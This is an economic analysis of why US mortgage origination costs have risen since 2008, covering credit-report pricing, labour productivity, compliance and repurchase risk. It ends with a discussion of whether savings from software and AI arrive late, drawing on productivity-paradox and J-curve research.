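A lender that sells to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac has to buy a credit report that combines data from Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, each of which also supplies a credit score. For nearly three decades, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accepted only scores from Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), which collects a royalty every time a lender buys one. The table combines the royalties in HousingWire's price history with the 2026 figure from Hawley (2026), a letter in which US senator Josh Hawley demands FICO's pricing documents.

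| Year | FICO royalty per score |
|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.50–$0.60 |
| 2023 | $0.60–$2.75 |
| 2024 | $3.50 |
| 2025 | $4.95 |
| 2026 | $10.00 |

In 2026 lenders can also choose a plan that keeps the $4.95 royalty and adds a fee when the loan closes. Even at $10 each, three scores make up only $30 of the roughly $90 cost of the whole report, so the credit bureaus and resellers take most of the money, as FICO argues in its own defence. The Mortgage Bankers Association blames both sides, since lenders must buy from all three bureaus and none of them has to compete for the order.

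Competition between credit scores has not lowered the price of credit reports so far. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have begun to accept VantageScore 4.0, a rival score that the three credit bureaus own jointly. HousingWire reports that Experian cut the price of that score and raised the price of its credit reports. Resellers told the outlet that report prices had risen by as much as 50% in 2026.

Sources disagree on how much credit reports add to the cost of a closed loan. The Community Home Lenders of America, a trade group for independent lenders, surveyed its members and put the cost at about $50 per closed loan in 2022, $150 to $250 in early 2024 and about $540 in 2026, according to HousingWire. National Mortgage Professional's *FICO Called Out For Hefty Price Hikes* gives the survey's 2022 figure as $50 to $100. The group is campaigning against FICO's prices, so it has a reason to publish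 high numbers. Lazerson (2026), in *The Cost of FICO Mortgage Credit Reports Has Soared for Borrowers*, found that the most a major lender charged at closing was $360 for a couple and $180 for a single borrower.

These figures are more consistent than they seem. At $90 each, $540 buys six reports. A couple needs two reports for each credit check, and lenders often check at least twice. Since 69% of applications close, four reports per application comes to 5.8 per closed loan, or about $520. A single borrower needs half as many, which cost about $260. The average in 2026 is therefore probably between $260 and $520, and the survey figure reflects the expensive end. At 2025's lower prices, the increase since 2022 would have been $300 at most.

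Not all of that is part of the lender's cost, because borrowers often pay for the reports when the loan closes. The lender is more likely to pay for them when an application fails, though according to Hawley's letter applicants often pay then too. Credit reports are a small part of the total, but their price has risen faster than any other cost for which there are good figures.

### Wages and the labour in each loan

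A string quartet takes as long to play today as it did two centuries ago, and still takes four people. Factory workers produce far more in an hour than they used to, and their pay has risen accordingly. Concert halls have to raise musicians' pay as well, or the musicians will leave for other jobs. Because the musicians play no more music per hour than before, concerts become steadily more expensive compared with factory goods, even if no one is wasteful. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s.

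If a mortgage takes as many hours of work as before, its labour cost should rise with wages elsewhere in the economy. Average hourly pay in American private-sector jobs rose by about 68% between 2008 and 2025, while consumer prices rose by about 50%, a real increase in pay of about 12%. Personnel accounts for about two-thirds of production costs, or $4,700 of the $7,050 (in 2025 dollars) that a loan cost in 2008. Twelve percent of $4,700 is about $560. Roughly half of that is pay for sales staff, whose commissions already account for some of the increase in cost per loan, so wages add between $280 and $560.

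The explanation depends on labour per loan staying about the same. These are the published averages, with an estimate for 2025.

| Period | Loans closed per production employee per month |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 3.7 |
| 2013 | 2.6 |
| Late 2015 | 2.4 |
| Early 2016 | 2.0 |
| Early 2017 | 1.7 |
| 2020 | 3.3 |
| 2021 | 2.5 |
| 2025 | about 1.9 |

The figures for late 2015 and early 2016 come from Mortgage Daily (2016), and the 2017 figure comes from a later Mortgage Daily report. First quarters are seasonally weak. The 2025 estimate divides the year's loans per company by 12 months and by about 318 employees, the average of the two quarterly headcounts in National Mortgage News' *Cost cutting helps drive IMBs to best numbers since 2021*. For 2021, the same method gives the published figure of 2.5. Medians show a similar pattern, at 1.6 in 2018, 1.4 in 2022, and a record low of 1.0 in the last quarter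 of 2022.

Changes in loan volume cause most of the ups and downs in cost per loan, so it is fairest to compare years with similar volume. The average company made nearly as many loans in 2025 as in 2013. At the 2013 rate of loans per production employee, it would have needed about 233 production employees in 2025, but it had about 318. Some of the gap exists because purchase loans take more steps than refinances, and purchases grew from 57% of these lenders' business in 2013 to 79% in 2025.

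Software should have helped most in fulfilment, which shows the clearest decline. MBA Newslink's *MBA Chart of the Week July 8, 2002* (2022) compares retail lenders in 2003 and 2021, both boom years.

| Job | Loans closed per person per month, 2003 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Underwriter | 115 | 28 |
| Closer | 87 | 43 |
| Processor | 23 | 13 |

An underwriter handled more than five closed loans per working day in 2003, but little more than one in 2021. Across the three jobs, a loan took about 10 hours of fulfilment labour in 2003 and about 22 in 2021, assuming a 160-hour month. At 2003 productivity, an independent lender's fulfilment cost would be about $1,140 per loan instead of $2,440.

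That $1,300 difference probably overstates how much the decline contributed to the rise in costs since 2008, because some of the decline may have happened earlier. Lenders also moved many simple refinances out of the retail channel, which left retail staff with harder files. Even so, the decline is far too large to fit the textbook version of Baumol's cost disease, in which productivity stays flat while wages rise. Mortgage staff now spend more time on each loan, at higher wages.

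### Software on top of old steps

Mortgage software vendors often say that lenders add new tools to old procedures, so staff retype data between systems and check by hand what the computer has already checked. The vendors usually propose their own product as the remedy, so the claim needs independent support.

Freddie Mac is not neutral, since it promotes its own automated tools, but it can see the financial reports that independent lenders have to file. These show that technology rose from 2% to 4% of the cost per loan in the three years to 2023, or from about $210 to about $490 per loan in 2025 dollars. Some of the increase came from lenders spreading their licence fees over fewer loans. In interviews with Freddie Mac's researchers, executives also complained that new tools often did not connect with older systems, and that suppliers had doubled some prices in a short time. A few companies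 had gone back to manual work to save money.

Freddie Mac's estimates of what its tools save deserve more caution. It estimates that they save between $227 and $574 per loan in staff time and funding costs. The gap between heavy and light users is $1,500, so at least three-fifths of it must come from something else, such as better management or easier loans. The value Freddie Mac puts on staff time also varies a great deal. In its 2021 study, it valued an hour of saved processing and underwriting at $132, including overheads. In its 2024 study, it estimated that a tool that checks income and assets saves 9.9 hours per loan, which it valued at $198, or $20 an hour.

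The best evidence that rebuilding the process matters is Freddie Mac's comparison of online specialists with other independent lenders in late 2020. The specialists spent about $7,900 per loan, 13% less than the $9,100 the others spent. But this was during a refinancing boom, and refinances cost less to make, so some of the $1,200 difference may come from a different mix of loans.

There is little independent evidence of duplicated work. The KPMG survey of the late 1990s found underwriters repeating the computer's work, and the fall in loans per underwriter would be expected if they had continued to do so. Neither source measures how long the rechecking takes. If underwriters recheck partly because they fear repurchase demands, as the survey's author thought, better-connected software would save less than its sellers promise.

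### What each explanation is worth

The table ranks the six explanations by how much of the $4,000 real increase since 2008 each could account for. The software figure covers only lenders' spending on technology, because nobody has a good estimate of the duplicated labour.

| Explanation | Added to the real cost per loan, 2008–2025 | Effect in the short run |
|---|---|---|
| Commissions on larger loans | $470–$940 | Small |
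| Wages rising faster than prices | $280–$560 | Small |
| Software bills | About $280 | Nearly all since 2020 |
| Credit reports | Up to $300 | Nearly all since 2022, and growing in 2026 |
| Volume | Close to zero | Up to about $1,500 between a boom and a slump |
| Pull-through | Close to zero for independents | Up to about $35 for each point lost |

Of the six explanations, volume best explains why loans cost more in late 2026 than they did that spring, while commissions explain the most over the longer period. Over that longer period, the six together account for between $1,000 and $2,100, which is at most about half of the increase.

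The extra fulfilment labour could account for up to $1,300 of the rest. Some of it comes from duplicated work and some from the shift towards purchase loans. MBA Newslink lists regulation and compliance first among the possible causes, and also includes staff turnover, difficult appraisals and fear of repurchase demands.

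## How much of the cost comes from regulation?

Lenders' published figures explain at most about half of the $4,000 real rise in the cost of a mortgage since 2008. Regulation is a common explanation for the rest, but its effect is hard to measure because lenders don't record compliance costs separately. A processor who asks a borrower for a second pay stub may be following a federal rule, Fannie Mae's guide, the lender's own policy or ordinary caution.

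Compliance cost is what a firm spends to meet legal rules, mostly on staff time. Researchers have tried to estimate how much of firms' payroll goes to compliance, and have studied how costs changed when a particular rule took effect.

### Compliance as a share of pay

The most detailed estimate comes from Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*. They began with O*NET, a database that lists about 22 one-sentence tasks for each American occupation and rates each task's importance to the job. They searched all 19,636 tasks for "regulation", "regulations" and "regulatory", then for 34 less certain terms, such as statutes and ordinances. After discarding false matches, such as a programmer's "codes", they had 829 tasks related to regulation. They weighted each task between 0 and 1, giving less weight to tasks that matched only the less certain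 terms or had several purposes.

For each occupation, they averaged these weights, counting important tasks more heavily. Compliance officers score 0.343, meaning they spend about 34% of their hours on regulation. Lawyers score 0.204, and about two-thirds of occupations score zero. The last step combines the scores with a federal survey of pay at about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014. For example, a firm that pays $1 million to compliance officers and $9 million to people in jobs that score zero spends $343,000 on compliance, or 3.4% of its wage bill.

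By this count the average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance. A broader version, which counts every matching task in full and adds tax compliance, gives 3.33%. The national total for 2014 was between $79 billion and $239 billion. Half of firms spent less than about 0.9% of their wage bill, and one in 200 spent more than 10%.

Federal agencies also estimate how many hours people will spend complying with each rule. The narrower count implies about half the hours the agencies estimate, and the broader one about a fifth more. *Regulatory Intensity and Firm-Specific Exposure* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) uses the agencies' estimates and finds that companies with a heavier burden spend more of their revenue on overheads and hire fewer people.

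Finance firms spend a larger share of pay on compliance than the average firm. On the narrower count, firms in credit intermediation, which includes banks, card issuers and mortgage lenders, spent 2.41%, and securities firms spent 2.73%. Trebbi and colleagues give no figure for mortgage lenders alone. Pay makes up about two-thirds of the $11,094 it cost to make a mortgage in 2025, or roughly $7,400. At 2.41% of pay, compliance would cost about $180 per loan. If the broader count raises the share for lenders in the same proportion as for other firms, compliance would cost about 6% of pay, or $440 per loan. Compliance work would then account for between 2% and 4% of the cost of making a mortgage.

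The increase since 2008 looks smaller still. To test their method, Trebbi and colleagues compared credit card issuers with other non-bank lenders, including mortgage companies, before and after a 2009 law restricted card fees. The other lenders' compliance share stayed nearly flat until the data end in 2014, and the card issuers' share rose by 0.42 percentage points relative to it. The same increase at a mortgage lender would add about $30 per loan.

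This method could easily miss the changes that matter most in mortgages. Trebbi and colleagues use one edition of the task database for every year, so an occupation's score never changes. If a new rule makes underwriters spend five times as long on each file, the measured share rises only if lenders employ more underwriters relative to other staff. The underwriters' tasks must also count as regulatory, and checking a borrower's income may not, because the task's description might not mention a rule. The estimate of $180 to $440 is best read as the cost of explicitly regulatory work.

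### Firm size and enforcement

Compliance takes up the largest share of pay at firms with about 500 employees, 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest. Small firms are exempt from many rules, while large firms can afford specialists who do the work more efficiently. The average independent mortgage bank had about 318 production employees in 2025, so it is probably not far from the size at which compliance takes up the largest share of pay.

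Firms might also spend more because inspectors are more likely to catch violations. To separate this effect from the effect of the rules themselves, Trebbi and colleagues collected records from 12 federal agencies. They measured changes in the rules by the hours of compliance work each agency expected its new rules to add and its retired rules to remove, and changes in enforcement by the number of agency staff in regulatory jobs.

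Spending on about 49% of the 829 tasks responded mainly to changes in rules, and spending on 16% mainly to changes in enforcement. The other 35% showed no clear difference. The share of payroll spent on compliance is 0.57 percentage points higher at firms with about 500 employees than at the smallest firms, and the tasks that respond to rules account for 0.55 points of that gap.

So differences in enforcement don't explain why mid-sized firms spend the most, but they could still matter a great deal in mortgage lending. The 12 agencies don't include the consumer bureau that writes most mortgage disclosure rules or the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The staff count also leaves out Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac themselves, which enforce their standards by contract.

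### The 2015 disclosure rule

In October 2015, a rule from the U.S. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) replaced four older mortgage forms with the Loan Estimate and the Closing Disclosure. The CFPB assessed the rule's effects in *Integrated Mortgage Disclosures Under the Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act* (2020).

The bureau asked lenders what they had spent to prepare for the rule. The median answer was $146 for each loan they made in 2015, or 2.0% of the average cost of making a loan, compared with the $135 the bureau had predicted. The middle half of the answers ran from $59 to $413. The median was $350 among the smallest quarter of lenders and $59 among the largest quarter. Much of the work cost about the same regardless of how many loans a lender made. Learning the rule and rewriting policies took 28% of the money, new software 27% and initial training 21%.

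Only 76 lenders gave usable answers, and the survey's participants made 4.8% of the year's loans. They also had to remember what they had spent more than four years earlier. But even if the true figure were twice as high, a one-time cost in 2015 could not explain why loans are expensive now.

The ongoing cost is more important and harder to measure. About three-quarters of the lenders said the rule had raised it, and more than half said that training and issuing revised forms had raised it significantly. The Mortgage Bankers Association's figures, however, show no unusual jump when the rule took effect. The CFPB estimated that the fall in lending would have raised the cost per loan by 7.1% in the last quarter of 2015. The actual rise was 8.4%, and the difference, about $95 per loan, is well within the normal variation.

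The cost per loan often changes by $1,000 from one year to the next, so this test couldn't detect a permanent increase of $100 or $200. Other new mortgage rules took effect at about the same time, so it's also hard to isolate the effect of this one. A credit union trade group's estimate implies that the disclosure rule cost its members $846 per mortgage in 2016, but that includes work the older forms would have required anyway. The evidence makes an added cost of $500 or more unlikely for the typical independent lender. Depositories don't report to the same series, so their costs could have risen more.

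Closing companies also incurred some of the cost. The median closing company told the bureau that its ongoing cost per closing had risen from $400 to $500 and its revenue per closing from $600 to $725. Borrowers generally pay these companies directly, so the increase would barely show up in lenders' cost per loan.

### Repurchase demands after 2008

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac traditionally checked a loan's file for breaches of the lender's promises when the borrower defaulted, according to the inspector general of their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency. Before 2013, promises about underwriting lasted for the life of the loan, so the two companies could demand that the lender buy the loan back many years after selling it.

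Defaults soared after house prices collapsed, and so did demands that lenders buy back mortgages. By February 2012 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had asked lenders to buy back about $76.4 billion of mortgages, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *New GSE Disclosures Show Lenders Bought Back Nearly Half of Repurchase Demands* (2012). The two companies later withdrew 37.3% of the demands.

Because the lender's promise was about the file, a lender could have to take back a loan even if the borrower had never missed a payment. This seems to have been rare. In HousingWire's *Incomplete OIG report overstates the risks of FHFA sunset plan*, researchers at the Urban Institute, a Washington think tank, counted repurchases of standard loans with full documentation. Of the 74,975 loans that lenders bought back from Freddie Mac, only 466 had a perfect payment record for the first three years. For Fannie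 Mae the figure was 1,991 out of 49,737. These counts may include borrowers who defaulted later, and they leave out loans that lenders took back within three years while the borrower was still paying.

In October 2012 the companies also told lenders to expect more reviews of performing loans, not just defaulted ones, according to a newsletter from the federal housing department, HUD (2012).

Lenders responded with more checking. Underwriters handled about 180 applications a month in 2002 and about 34 in 2015, or roughly one hour per application rising to five, according to the trade group's figures in *Quantifying the Tightness of Mortgage Credit and Assessing Policy Actions* (Goodman, 2017). Goodman attributes the change to lenders' fear that a loan's buyer would find some small error after a default and force them to take the loan back. Mark Zandi and Jim Parrott made a similar argument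 in a white paper summarised by Inside Mortgage Finance (2013), saying Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were "nitpicking over trivial mistakes" that better underwriting could not prevent.

Lenders' fear of having to buy back loans is easier to justify from the loans they made in 2007 than from the longer record. Repurchases peaked with the 2007 loans, when lenders had to buy back about 2% of the fully documented loans they had sold to Fannie Mae, not counting bulk settlements. If a lender loses $50,000 on each loan it takes back, the expected loss at that rate is $1,000 on every loan it sells, and spending another $500 per loan on checking would pay for itself if it halved the risk. Over the whole period from 1999, lenders bought back only about one in 290 of the loans in the Urban Institute's data, which makes the expected loss about $170. Five hours of underwriting is hard to justify at that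 rate, unless the lender fears another 2007. Small lenders have good reason to, because they have little capital to absorb a wave of repurchases.

The fear should have eased after 2013, when the FHFA began to limit lenders' liability. According to FHFA OIG, lenders no longer had to answer for most underwriting errors on loans sold from January of that year once the borrower had paid on time for three years, or for one or five years in some cases. In 2014 the FHFA began allowing two late payments in those three years. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac later introduced an independent process for settling disputes and a scale of penalties under which only serious defects would lead to a repurchase.

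But underwriters did not speed up much. If about 70% of applications closed, Goodman's figure of 34 applications a month in 2015 works out to about 24 closed loans. In 2021, a boom year with many simple refinances, the average underwriter closed only 28. Either lenders were still afraid or fear was not the main reason for the extra work. New laws, more difficult loans and habit could each have kept the hours high. Some of the slowdown may also have happened before 2008, when repurchases were not yet a big problem.

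The law affected loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) more directly. Lenders must certify that these loans meet every rule, and under the False Claims Act a lender that knowingly makes a false certification can owe three times the government's loss. By 2017 the government had collected nearly $5 billion in settlements, mostly from large lenders. This risk came from a statute, but Goodman argues that it frightened lenders so much because they could not tell which errors the Justice Department would pursue.

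Fear of repurchase demands probably explains part of the extra checking, and a larger part in 2012 than today. Underwriters account for over a third of the increase in fulfilment hours between 2003 and 2021, or roughly $500 of the $1,300 that slower fulfilment adds to each loan. If fear caused half of that, it added about $250 per loan. That is somewhat more than the $180 estimated for openly regulatory work alone, but far too little to explain the whole rise in costs.

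### Does cheaper compliance lead to more of it?

Spending on compliance equals the price of a compliance task multiplied by the number of tasks. If software halves the price of checking a bank statement, lenders spend half as much on these checks if they make the same number, but save nothing if they make twice as many.

The number might rise for several reasons. Regulators have to consider how much work a new rule will cause, so more rules look affordable when each task is cheaper. The CFPB, for example, adopted its disclosure rule after predicting that the ongoing cost would be negligible. Loan buyers benefit from checks that lenders pay for, so they have little reason to stop asking for them. Lenders may also choose to check more, because a check that wasn't worth doing at $50 may be worth doing at $5.

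In Trebbi and colleagues' model, a firm chooses how many compliance workers, *R*, to employ at a wage of *w*. With probability *p*, an inspector visits and imposes a fine of *S*/*R*, where *S* is the regulatory standard. The firm's expected cost is *wR* + *pS*/*R*, which is lowest when *R* is the square root of *pS*/*w*. Its spending on compliance, *wR*, is then the square root of *pSw*. If the wage halves, the firm employs 41% more compliance workers, so its spending falls by only 29%.

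The table applies this to a lender that spends $1,000 per loan on compliance at first.

| Fall in the price of a task | Spending if the number of tasks stays the same | Spending in the model | Growth in tasks that would cancel the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500 | $710 | 2 times |
| 80% | $200 | $450 | 5 times |
| 90% | $100 | $320 | 10 times |

In the model, extra compliance cancels between a quarter and two-fifths of the saving. Regulators could cancel the rest by raising the standard, because spending depends equally on the standard *S* and the price *w*. If the price halves and the standard doubles, the firm spends as much as before. The model is only an illustration, because its square root comes from the assumed shape of the fine.

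The history of underwriting is the best evidence that the number of tasks can grow. Between 2002 and 2015, software made many checks faster, yet the hours per application rose about fivefold, so lenders must have done far more checks or taken much more care over each. Faster checks did not necessarily cause the increase, because the housing crash would have made lenders more careful even if their software had never improved.

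The evidence from the wider economy is weaker. Compliance's share of pay rose from 1.49% in 2002 to 1.59% in 2014, even though computers became much cheaper. In an earlier draft of the same study, Trebbi and Zhang (2023) classify over 60% of the federal rules approved since 1980 as mainly requests for information. Agencies might issue more of these rules if answering them became cheap, but the count doesn't show whether they have. California's plan to collect a standard file of loan data in its 2027 exams may be an early example of such an increase.

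Cheaper checking can also lead the buyer of a loan to ask for less, as it did at Fannie Mae. In late 2016 Fannie Mae introduced Day 1 Certainty, a programme that releases lenders from their promises about a borrower's income, assets and employment if Fannie Mae can verify them automatically when the loan is made. It also dropped the property inspection for some refinances.

Large firms are another comparison, because their specialists do compliance work more efficiently. Specialists' share of compliance spending almost triples between firms of 50 employees and firms of 5,000. The share of pay spent on compliance is about 15% lower at the largest firms than at mid-sized ones, which suggests that firms don't always respond to cheaper compliance by doing enough extra to cancel the saving. Part of that gap may exist because some rules take the same effort at any firm size.

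Nobody seems to have tested the idea directly by following a regulated firm whose compliance work suddenly became cheaper. A partial offset, roughly like the one in the model, seems more likely than either extreme. Much depends on who is liable for mistakes. Under Day 1 Certainty, Fannie Mae accepted the risk that its automated check was wrong, so lenders had less reason to repeat the check. If a tool makes checking cheaper but the lender remains liable, the lender has a reason to check more.

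### Costs that don't appear in the wage bill

Trebbi and colleagues list several costs that their method leaves out. One is payments to outside lawyers and consultants, but these make up only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance, according to an industry survey. The costs of setting up a compliance system and of giving up a profitable investment because of legal risk are probably more important omissions. They also do not try to measure the benefits of regulation.

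Delays can cost borrowers money. After the disclosure rule took effect, home purchases took about 13% longer to close, and closing times stayed above normal for up to two years. A buyer whose closing is delayed can lose a locked interest rate or have to pay for storage, and neither cost appears in a lender's accounts.

Lenders' caution is probably more expensive. Fannie Mae might accept a borrower with a credit score of 620, while a lender worried about having to buy back the loan insists on 660. The FHFA acknowledges in its *Representation and Warranty Framework* that uncertainty about repurchases can contribute to such extra requirements, which affect the cost of lending and may reduce access to credit. From past loans, Goodman estimates that 12.3% of the mortgages made in 2001 could have been expected to become seriously delinquent, compared with 5.1% of those made in mid-2016.

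Lenders had other reasons to avoid risky borrowers. Collecting payments on a delinquent loan cost an average of $2,386 in 2015, compared with $181 for a loan in good standing. New rules on how to treat struggling borrowers probably contributed to the difference. Several of the largest banks also tried to move out of FHA lending after settling with the Justice Department.

Some loans were therefore never made. Between 2001 and 2015, the number of loans to borrowers with credit scores below 660 fell by 65%, while the number to borrowers above 700 fell by only 1.4%. If lending to all groups had fallen by 1.4%, lenders would have made 1.1 million more loans in 2015, on top of the roughly 3.5 million they made. The same calculation gives 6.3 million missing loans for 2009 to 2015. Goodman considers this an overstatement, because some people with low scores may have been less keen to buy after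 watching friends and relatives lose their homes. Even half as many missing loans would be a large loss, and spreading lenders' overheads over fewer loans may also have raised the cost per loan a little.

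## Are the savings from new technology late, or do they never come?

Software made many steps of mortgage lending faster, but by 2021 each loan took more than twice as much fulfilment work as in 2003. People who expect AI to do better often reply that the big savings from a new technology come decades later, once firms have reorganised around it, so lenders' record so far is a poor guide to the future. The history of factories supports this view, but the history of finance mostly doesn't.

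### Solow's remark

In July 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote in the New York Times Book Review that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," according to Reed College's *Case of the Day*. Economists came to use the term "productivity paradox" for heavy investment in a technology without a matching rise in measured productivity.

The productivity figures behind the remark were poor. Economists measure the efficiency of a whole economy by total factor productivity, which is how much it produces from a given amount of labour and capital. In the United States it grew by about 1.45% a year between 1929 and 1966 and by 0.04% a year between 1966 and 1989. The same workers and machines would double their output in about 48 years at the earlier rate and in more than 1,700 at the later one.

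In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), the economic historian Paul David sorted his colleagues' answers into three groups. Some thought the statistics missed real gains, and others thought enthusiasts had oversold computers. David belonged to the third group, which believed in the gains but expected the transition to be slow and expensive.

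The sceptics had a good point about scale. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) lists among the proposed explanations that computers were not in fact everywhere, because they were a small share of the capital stock. David cites Daniel Sichel's estimate that hardware and software together added only about a quarter of a percentage point a year to growth between 1987 and 1993. That explains why computers produced no boom, but not why productivity growth had collapsed. It recovered in the late 1990s and faded again in the mid-2000s, which gave both optimists and sceptics some support.

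### Why factories waited for electric motors

David had set out his case in 1990, in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, by comparing computers with electric motors.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft that ran below the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. The whole shaft had to turn even if only one machine was in use. Owners built factories several storeys high to keep the machines close to the engine, and arranged them to suit the shafts, even when another order would have suited the work better.

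Manufacturers began using electric motors in about 1884. At first many replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. In 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, but by 1929 they provided about 78% (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*).

The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. They could then line machines up in the order of the work, put them in single-storey buildings that were cheaper and easier to extend, and stop one machine without stopping the others. Devine concludes that electricity's energy savings mattered less than the extra output manufacturers got from the same workers and equipment.

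In passages quoted in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, David explains that owners waited because replacing a factory that still worked wasn't profitable, and that unit drive spread in the 1920s as companies built new factories. He attributed roughly half of that decade's speed-up in manufacturing productivity growth to the spread of electric motors.

Early mortgage software sped up the underwriter's decision but left the rest of the process as it was, much as some factories first adopted electricity by attaching a large motor to the old drive shaft.

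But David chose electricity as his comparison knowing that it had eventually raised productivity. Firms have also reorganised around ideas that failed, and those cases aren't used as comparisons. David himself warned in 2000 that firms can spend a great deal exploring "blind alleys" and that positive effects on productivity are not assured.

### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) gives a formula for this kind of history. A company adopting a major new technology has to do much more than buy it. It also has to train staff, write new procedures and work out who should do what. Accountants mostly treat this work as an ordinary expense, although the company is building something it will use for years.

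Suppose a lender has 300 employees who close 600 loans a month, or two each. It assigns 30 of them to redesign the process for a year, and the other 270 close 540 loans a month. Measured productivity falls to 1.8 loans per employee, because the redesign doesn't count as output. The next year, all 300 employees return to lending and close 750 loans a month. Measured productivity rises to 2.5, but this overstates productivity because it leaves out the 30 person-years of work that made the increase possible. On a graph, the dip and later rise look roughly like the letter J.

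For the growth rate of productivity in a whole economy, the formula for one type of technology is:

true growth − measured growth = (*λ*/*z* − 1) × *s* × (*i* − *k*)

Here *z* is the price of a unit of the technology and *λ* is what the unit is worth once it is installed and working, including the associated training and redesign, so *λ*/*z* − 1 is the hidden investment per dollar of recorded investment. Recorded investment in the technology is a share *s* of output and grows at rate *i*, while the stock of installed capital grows at rate *k*. With several technologies, the total error is the sum of the errors for each one.

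Suppose each dollar spent on software requires two dollars of hidden training and redesign, so that *λ*/*z* is 3, and that true productivity grows by a steady 1.5% a year.

| Stage | Share of output (*s*) | Growth of investment (*i*) | Growth of stock (*k*) | Error, in points | Measured productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms rush to invest | 2% | 35% | 10% | 2 × 2% × 25% = 1.0 | 0.5% |
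| Investment levels off | 4% | 2% | 7% | 2 × 4% × −5% = −0.4 | 1.9% |
| Steady state | 4% | 3% | 3% | 0 | 1.5% |

In the last row, the hidden investment continues but no longer distorts the growth rate, because the amount that pays off each year matches what the formula assumes.

To estimate *λ*/*z*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare companies' stock market values with the assets on their books and treat the excess as hidden capital. The abstract of a later draft, on the National Bureau of Economic Research website, gives the result for computer hardware and software. Adjusted productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017, with the gap still widening by about 0.3 percentage points a year. On this estimate, decades after companies began buying computers, the official figures were still understating growth and had not yet reached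 the period in which they overstate it.

The 2018 paper also examines whether AI could explain the recent slowdown in American growth. That explanation would have required about $107 billion of hidden investment in 2017. Companies' recorded spending on AI was $26 billion to $39 billion in 2016, so each recorded dollar would have needed $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment. The paper considers that plausible, since an earlier study had found that each dollar of computer capital was associated with as much as $12 of market value, but it suggests AI's effect had become noticeable only very recently.

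The theory makes sense, but it is hard to disprove while the dip lasts, because low productivity could mean that firms are making hidden investments or that they are wasting money. The model assumes that hidden investments are worth what they cost, so a failed redesign and a successful one look the same until the gains are due. Stock prices are an unreliable way to tell them apart, because investors also pay for market power and fashionable ideas.

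### A century of finance

Finance has had plenty of time to benefit from new technology. *Has the U.S. Finance Industry Become Less Efficient?* (Philippon 2015) measures what Americans paid over 130 years for financial intermediation, the work of moving money from savers to borrowers.

His unit cost is the finance industry's annual income divided by the amount of assets it handles. The income is all the fees and interest margins that households and companies pay the industry, and the assets include loans, bonds, shares and deposits. If the industry earns $2 a year for every $100 of assets, the unit cost is 2%.

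Philippon found that the unit cost of finance was around 2% a year across the whole period (the published article gives a range of 1.5% to 2%). Finance grew a great deal as a share of the economy in the 1920s and again after 1980, but mostly because there were more assets to handle. Total cost rose in proportion to those assets, with no savings from scale. The telephone, the mainframe and the internet do not seem to have lowered the unit cost. In his working paper, he found that it had risen over the previous 30 years.

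This is a serious problem for the "late" view, since electric motors transformed factories in under half a century. But there are good replies, including Philippon's own, which is that some borrowers take more work per dollar than others. Lenders find it harder to judge a young company or a household with little savings than a large, established firm, so if they take on more of the difficult cases and their unit cost stays constant, they have become more efficient. Philippon found that adjusting for this made a large difference.

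A second objection concerns the denominator. In *The Growth of Finance* (2013), Robin Greenwood and David Scharfstein traced much of the industry's growth between 1980 and 2007 to asset managers' fees, which grew as share prices rose, and to fees on household credit, especially mortgages. Such fees, like loan officers' commissions, grow with the amount managed or lent even when the paperwork doesn't, so technology may have cut the work per loan while the customary percentage kept the price up.

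Refinancing complicates the measure too. Borrowers who refinance when rates fall pay their lender again, which raises the industry's income without adding to the loans outstanding. Software that made refinancing quicker could therefore have saved households interest while making finance look less efficient.

Philippon's fraction includes profit as well as wages and equipment, so it is closer to a price than a cost. It is better evidence that customers didn't get the savings than that there were no savings. The difference matters for mortgages, where online lenders were faster than their rivals but charged about the same interest rates. That fits his finding, but nobody has measured whether online lenders were cheaper to run in an ordinary year.

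### What companies have gained from AI so far

AI seems to make workers more productive at some tasks. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, cite a study of customer support agents at a software company, where those with a generative AI assistant were 15% more productive on average and the least skilled gained up to 36%. But they also cite an experiment in which management consultants were 19 percentage points less likely to be right when they used AI on a task it was bad at.

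A 15% productivity gain for some workers doesn't necessarily make their company 15% more productive. Extra underwriting capacity does little for a lender that is waiting for an appraisal. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas expects such bottlenecks to delay gains in the wider statistics and suggests that companies may now be on the falling part of the J-curve.

The best evidence of a J-curve comes from American factories. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses detailed Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021 and finds that manufacturers that adopted AI lost productivity and profit at first. They held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and shed workers. Gains came later, and were clearest among early adopters that stayed in business. If some adopters failed, the survivors' results overstate the benefits of adoption. Co-author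 Erik Brynjolfsson also helped develop the J-curve theory, so it would be useful for other researchers to repeat the test. The study is mostly about machines that inspect, predict and move things, and its data end before ChatGPT's release.

For generative AI, the most relevant study is *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in July and was revised in November. It covers large listed American companies from 2016 to 2025. Yu and colleagues used the companies' annual reports to the securities regulator because companies must not mislead investors in them. They collected every paragraph about AI from these reports and had a language model score each company from 1 (no sign of use) to 5 (AI is central to strategy and embedded across the business).

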